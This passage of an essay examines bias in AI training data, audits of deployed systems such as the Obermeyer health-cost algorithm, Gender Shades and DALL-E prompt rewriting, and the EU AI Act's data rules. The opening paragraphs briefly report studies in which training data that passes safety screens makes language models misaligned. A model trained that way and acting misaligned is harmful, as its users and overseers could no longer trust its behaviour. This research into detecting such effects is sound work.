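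These results also limit what screening a dataset alone can reveal. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes training data containing false statements that made a model misaligned. One screening program flagged at most 2.25% of the samples from any such dataset and another at most 1.25%, although both flagged at least three quarters of the examples of bad medical advice. Balcells Obeso and co-authors reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. Some data may be entirely appropriate in their original context. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) proposes that a model trained on examples of researchers rightly sharing open data may then share data that should stay private.

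### Older, synthetic and rewritten text

A more drastic option is to replace the whole corpus. Researchers interested in history and forecasting have trained models only on text from before a certain date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. TypewriterLM, the subject of *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), has 7.24 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. Prompting can't substitute for replacing the corpus, because instructing a modern model to forget later events does not work reliably.

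Modern material can still get into a model meant to learn only from old texts. Talkie's makers avoided the newest software for reading scanned pages because it can insert modern facts into old text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model whose makers used a language model to sort books by date. A cut-off of 1930 removes stereotypes that arose later, but it also removes everything written since then against the older ones, so such a model would probably be a poor choice for judging women's job applications.

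Developers can also write new training text. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* summarises an experiment in which discussions of AI in the pretraining data made a model more misaligned, while synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, added late in pretraining, cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Adding text greatly changed an attitude in that experiment, but deleting text seems to work better for facts. When O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to their filtered data, the documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on the questions the models were meant to fail.

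In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its language model, Grok, to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, correcting errors and filling gaps, and would then retrain the model on the result. xAI does not appear to have reported whether it did so. It has since released Grokipedia, an AI-written alternative to Wikipedia. Trinity College Dublin's article *Grokipedia* objects that models like Grok have the biases of the web, including Wikipedia, because they learned from it. According to PsyPost, researchers who compared the two encyclopedias concluded that AI writing changes where bias enters and often makes it less visible. On Wikipedia, by contrast, readers can see editors arguing over a disputed sentence.

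Rewriting could still correct many plain mistakes, such as wrong dates. On contested questions, though, the rewriting model's existing leanings would influence what counted as an error. Retraining Grok on text written by Grok could also pass on hidden traits, since number-sequence experiments suggest that these pass most easily between closely related models.

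## Audits of deployed systems, and the rules that require better data

Researchers can rarely retrain a company's product on different data, so they usually audit it by running the finished system on known cases and comparing the results for different groups. Audits have led companies to repair several deployed systems, and in one case we know exactly what changed.

### A health-care program that predicted costs

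US hospitals offer some patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so many hospitals use software to choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital to examine one widely used program. They could also see the program's inputs, scores and label, which companies normally keep secret.

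The program did not use race. It was trained to predict a patient's medical costs over the following year, as a stand-in for medical need. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The scores predicted cost accurately. In the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everybody in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Cost was therefore a poor proxy for need. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found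 almost no bias, and more records of the same kind would not have helped.

To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real program has to predict, so its result does not show what a better label would achieve. The researchers tested that separately by training three new models in the same way on different labels.

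| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The resulting group accounted for less spending but more illness.

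The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the program's label to a combination of health and cost, keeping the same sample, inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

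This is unusually good evidence that data repair can work, because only the label changed. It also counts against the idea that a dataset's politics are permanent. Predicting cost suited a programme partly meant to save money, but the developers could choose a different goal once somebody pointed out the consequences. However, the 84% comes from past records, and the manufacturer had not yet adopted the new label when the researchers published. The new label may also miss illnesses in patients who seldom see a doctor, because nobody has diagnosed them. Changing the label also doesn't add places to the programme or remove the obstacles that kept spending on Black patients low.

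Human review had not corrected the bias. Doctors could enrol patients with scores well below the automatic threshold, but only 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while selecting those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

### Face analysis before and after an audit

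*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of commercial AI, tested software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, roughly balanced by gender and skin colour. Buolamwini and Gebru ran the pictures through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. In August 2018 Buolamwini and another colleague repeated the test and added two companies. The table gives the error rates.

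| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. The auditors had not given them the test photographs, but *Gender Shades* contained enough information for a company to rebuild the collection, so some of the improvement may be specific to this test. Overall accuracy also improved, which contradicts the common assumption that fairness must reduce accuracy.

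Differences in picture quality do not explain the original errors. The photographs of South Africa's members of parliament were consistently good for both lighter and darker skin, and *Gender Shades* reports that Microsoft's system misclassified only darker-skinned women in that group, 23.8% of them.

The reason the software improved is less clear. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training data, started collecting more, and improved the classifier. The retest measured the combined effect of these changes, so it cannot show whether new data alone would have been enough. The other companies disclosed too little to explain why their products improved.

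Error rates also depend on which answers an auditor counts. In its own version of the test, IBM measured an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate in the retest. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. That would be reasonable if customers ignored the rest, but a customer who used every answer would encounter the higher rate.

The results for Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, suggest that being named pushed the other companies to act. But nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we do not know how much they had improved by 2018.

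### Has face recognition become fair?

Guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising them, and fixing errors in one may not reduce errors in the other. NIST, the US standards institute, tests software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 it reported that most of these programs had different error rates for different demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, some wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, and African American women often had the highest rates of false matches.

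NIST still tracks the problem program by program. Its *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, of how false matches and missed matches vary by age, sex and race. The two errors do different harm, since a missed match may lock someone out of their phone and a false match may make them a suspect. Saying that face recognition has or hasn't become fair would hide this difference and the differences between products.

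Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers a third task, estimating a person's age from a picture. It reports that average errors and demographic gaps were falling among the newest programs companies had submitted to NIST by May 2026. This is again weak evidence about face matching.

Even a large improvement in a system's accuracy does not determine how people use its results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches by March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Better training data might have prevented the false match,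 but the police could also have prevented the arrest by comparing Woodruff with the footage.

Similarly, the gender-guessing products still offered only two answers after their repair. When Buolamwini and Gebru tested the products, the companies had not explained whether these answers meant biological sex or gender identity. We cannot judge from lower error rates whether a customer has a good reason to sort people this way, or whether some such systems should exist at all. IBM left the face recognition market in 2020, two years after halving its error rate for darker-skinned women.

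### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's attempt to automate hiring is the real case closest to the hypothetical firm. The company trained a model on its past hiring data to score job applications, and found that the model marked down applicants who mentioned activities associated with women, such as coaching a women's football team. According to people familiar with the project, engineers stopped the model from reacting to particular terms but could not rule out that it would react to other clues. Amazon eventually abandoned the tool, and said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates.

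The engineers were right to worry, because blocking the word "women's" leaves other proxies for gender in place, just as deleting the gender column does. If past recruiters had undervalued women, those proxies would still have helped the model predict the recruiters' decisions.

The case is weak evidence that biased data cannot be repaired, though critics often cite it as proof, because Amazon did not publish a test of the repaired model and nothing suggests that it had experts reassess the rejected women. It does illustrate that a company may find it cheaper to drop a system than to establish that it is fair. That may well be the right decision for a tool that was only meant to save recruiters' time.

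### More varied pictures from the same model

A company can sometimes make a system's output look less biased without changing what the model has learned. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make its image generator, DALL-E 2, reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but said that with it users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

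Offert and Phan (2024), in *A sign that spells*, describe how a Twitter user, Andy Baio, investigated the same day by asking for a picture of a person holding "a sign that spells" and leaving the sentence unfinished. The signs in some of the pictures read "woman", "black" or "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI's software was adding such words to the end of some users' requests before passing them to the model.

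Suppose that a model draws women in 5% of its pictures of lawyers, but always draws a woman when the request includes the word "female". If the software secretly adds that word to half of all requests, women will appear in 52.5% of the pictures (half of 100% plus half of 5%). An auditor who counted pictures before and after would report a large improvement, but the model would be unchanged, and anyone who could send it requests directly would still get women in only 5% of the pictures.

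Baio's test is good evidence that OpenAI added words, but it doesn't rule out that the company also changed the model. Offert and Phan are confident that it did not, and write that OpenAI fixed "the user" instead. Users reached the next version, DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT, which rewrote their requests and showed them the new wording. In one example from December 2023, "a lawyer" became "a young East Asian male lawyer".

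Whether this counts as debiasing depends on the definition. It can equalise how often groups appear, which may be enough for someone who wants varied pictures for a brochure. But it does not remove the association between lawyers and men, which could still show in details the added words do not control, such as who stands at the front of a group.

The health-care repair was more informative because the researchers knew that the label had changed and that the sample, inputs and training process had not. With DALL-E 2, outsiders saw only the requests and the pictures, and they learned what had happened through a trick that OpenAI had not anticipated.

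### What an audit of hiring software can miss

Employers can now ask a language model to assess applications. Auditors usually test such a model by changing one detail of an application and comparing the scores, but the result depends heavily on which detail they change. In Törnberg's 2026 tests, changing the dialect revealed a prejudice that changing applicants' names did not.

An audit could mislead the hypothetical firm in the same way. In the earlier example, the firm's model gave women suited to the job lower average scores because more of them had taken career breaks. If an auditor changed only the name on an application from Emma to James, the score would stay the same. The auditor would find no gender bias because the test left the career breaks unchanged, and the bias operated through them.

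The auditor would find the gap by comparing the scores of real men and women who were equally suited to the job. But that requires knowing who was suited, and the firm's records show only what its managers decided. Each method can therefore miss something, so a careful audit would use both. It would also need a second panel to assess some applicants independently, much as the health-care researchers used medical records to find out who was actually ill.

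None of these tests would show whether a language model's bias came from its pretraining text, from later training on people's ratings or from the employer's instructions. An employer can still reject the product based on the result. Developers need to know where the bias came from, because the fine-tuning experiments suggest that repairing the wrong dataset may achieve little.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

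The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some of this checking compulsory. Article 10 applies to developers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most hiring software. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. They must examine the data for biases that could endanger people's safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

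These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

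Systems already on the market get a further exemption. A company that starts selling a hiring program before December 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without meeting Article 10 until it significantly changes the design. Older systems will therefore be the last that have to comply, although their developers may have paid the least attention to bias.

The 2026 amendments also widened permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The permission used to cover only developers of high-risk systems, but now also covers organisations that use those systems and developers and users of other AI. It doesn't oblige these added groups to look for bias. The European Union gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, which could shut some groups out of a service even if the law doesn't class the tool as high-risk.

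The permission matters because a company that has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups or reweight its data to correct a gap. But collecting this information also creates risks, and the National Law Review reports that the EU's two data protection bodies asked for strict limits in January 2026. The final text allows a company to process sensitive data only where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The company must keep the sensitive data secure, may not share them with other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

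These conditions protect the people concerned, but they may make independent checks harder. An outside auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and a company that has deleted that information may need to collect it again to find out whether the bias has returned.

### Do such rules make politics into a technical problem?

Balayn and Gürses object to this whole approach in *Beyond Debiasing*, a report commissioned by the digital rights network EDRi in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They argue that EU policy documents treated cleaner datasets as a guarantee that systems would not discriminate, and gave too little attention to biases in models and in how people use their output. Their deeper objection is that such rules leave companies to decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. The foreword quotes their warning about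 "shifting political problems into the domain of design dominated by commercial actors".

This could happen at the hiring firm, whose applications look representative because they come from equal numbers of men and women. A bias examination would reveal the gap in hiring rates, and the firm could reweigh the records to close it and present the result as an appropriate measure. The wrong labels would remain, and nobody would have asked whether "suited" should include working late at short notice. Under the Act, developers of most hiring software assess their own compliance, so no outside inspector has to approve the choice.

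The health-care program would also have passed a narrow test of data quality. Its developers had millions of records with accurate costs, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Adding records from more Black patients would not have revealed the problem.

However, the final version of Article 10 requires more than balanced numbers. Developers must also write down what their data are supposed to measure, so a developer who used cost to stand in for medical need would have to say so. A regulator or a cautious employee could then question that assumption, though they might not.

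Balayn and Gürses want policymakers to limit debiasing to the narrow uses for which it works, and to put more effort into independent audits. They think people affected by a system should be able to trigger an audit, challenge the system and seek a ban. They also ask regulators to look beyond the finished product to concerns that no change to a training dataset would address: the working conditions and resources that go into making the product, and the power of the companies that own the computing infrastructure.

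### The case for requiring better data

The main argument for such rules is that companies often don't look for bias until somebody makes them. The health-care manufacturer had the data to find the racial gap, and confirmed it quickly once outsiders had described it. Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 20.8% to 1.5% in about a year. These problems had lasted because nobody responsible for the products had measured them or thought them important enough to fix.

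Voluntary audits cover only a few products. Obermeyer's team had unusual access to one program's inputs and label, and Buolamwini and Gebru could test software that anyone could buy. An applicant rejected by an employer's private system has neither kind of access. A legal duty to examine training data applies whether or not a researcher takes an interest, and it produces documents that authorities can demand later.

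Legislators can require better data for systems with a legitimate purpose and still make the political decision to forbid systems whose purpose is unacceptable. The AI Act also prohibits some uses of AI outright, and the 2026 amendments added a ban on systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. In some cases, American regulators have gone further and ordered companies to delete their models. The criticism by Balayn and Gürses is strongest where a government relies on data quality to avoid deciding whether a use is acceptable.

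When a system's purpose is acceptable, having no rule harms people such as the sicker patients who missed out on extra care. The most useful addition to Article 10 would be a check that does not depend on the developer's own labels. For a hiring system, independent assessors could review a random sample of rejected applicants, and an outside auditor could get secure access to the results.
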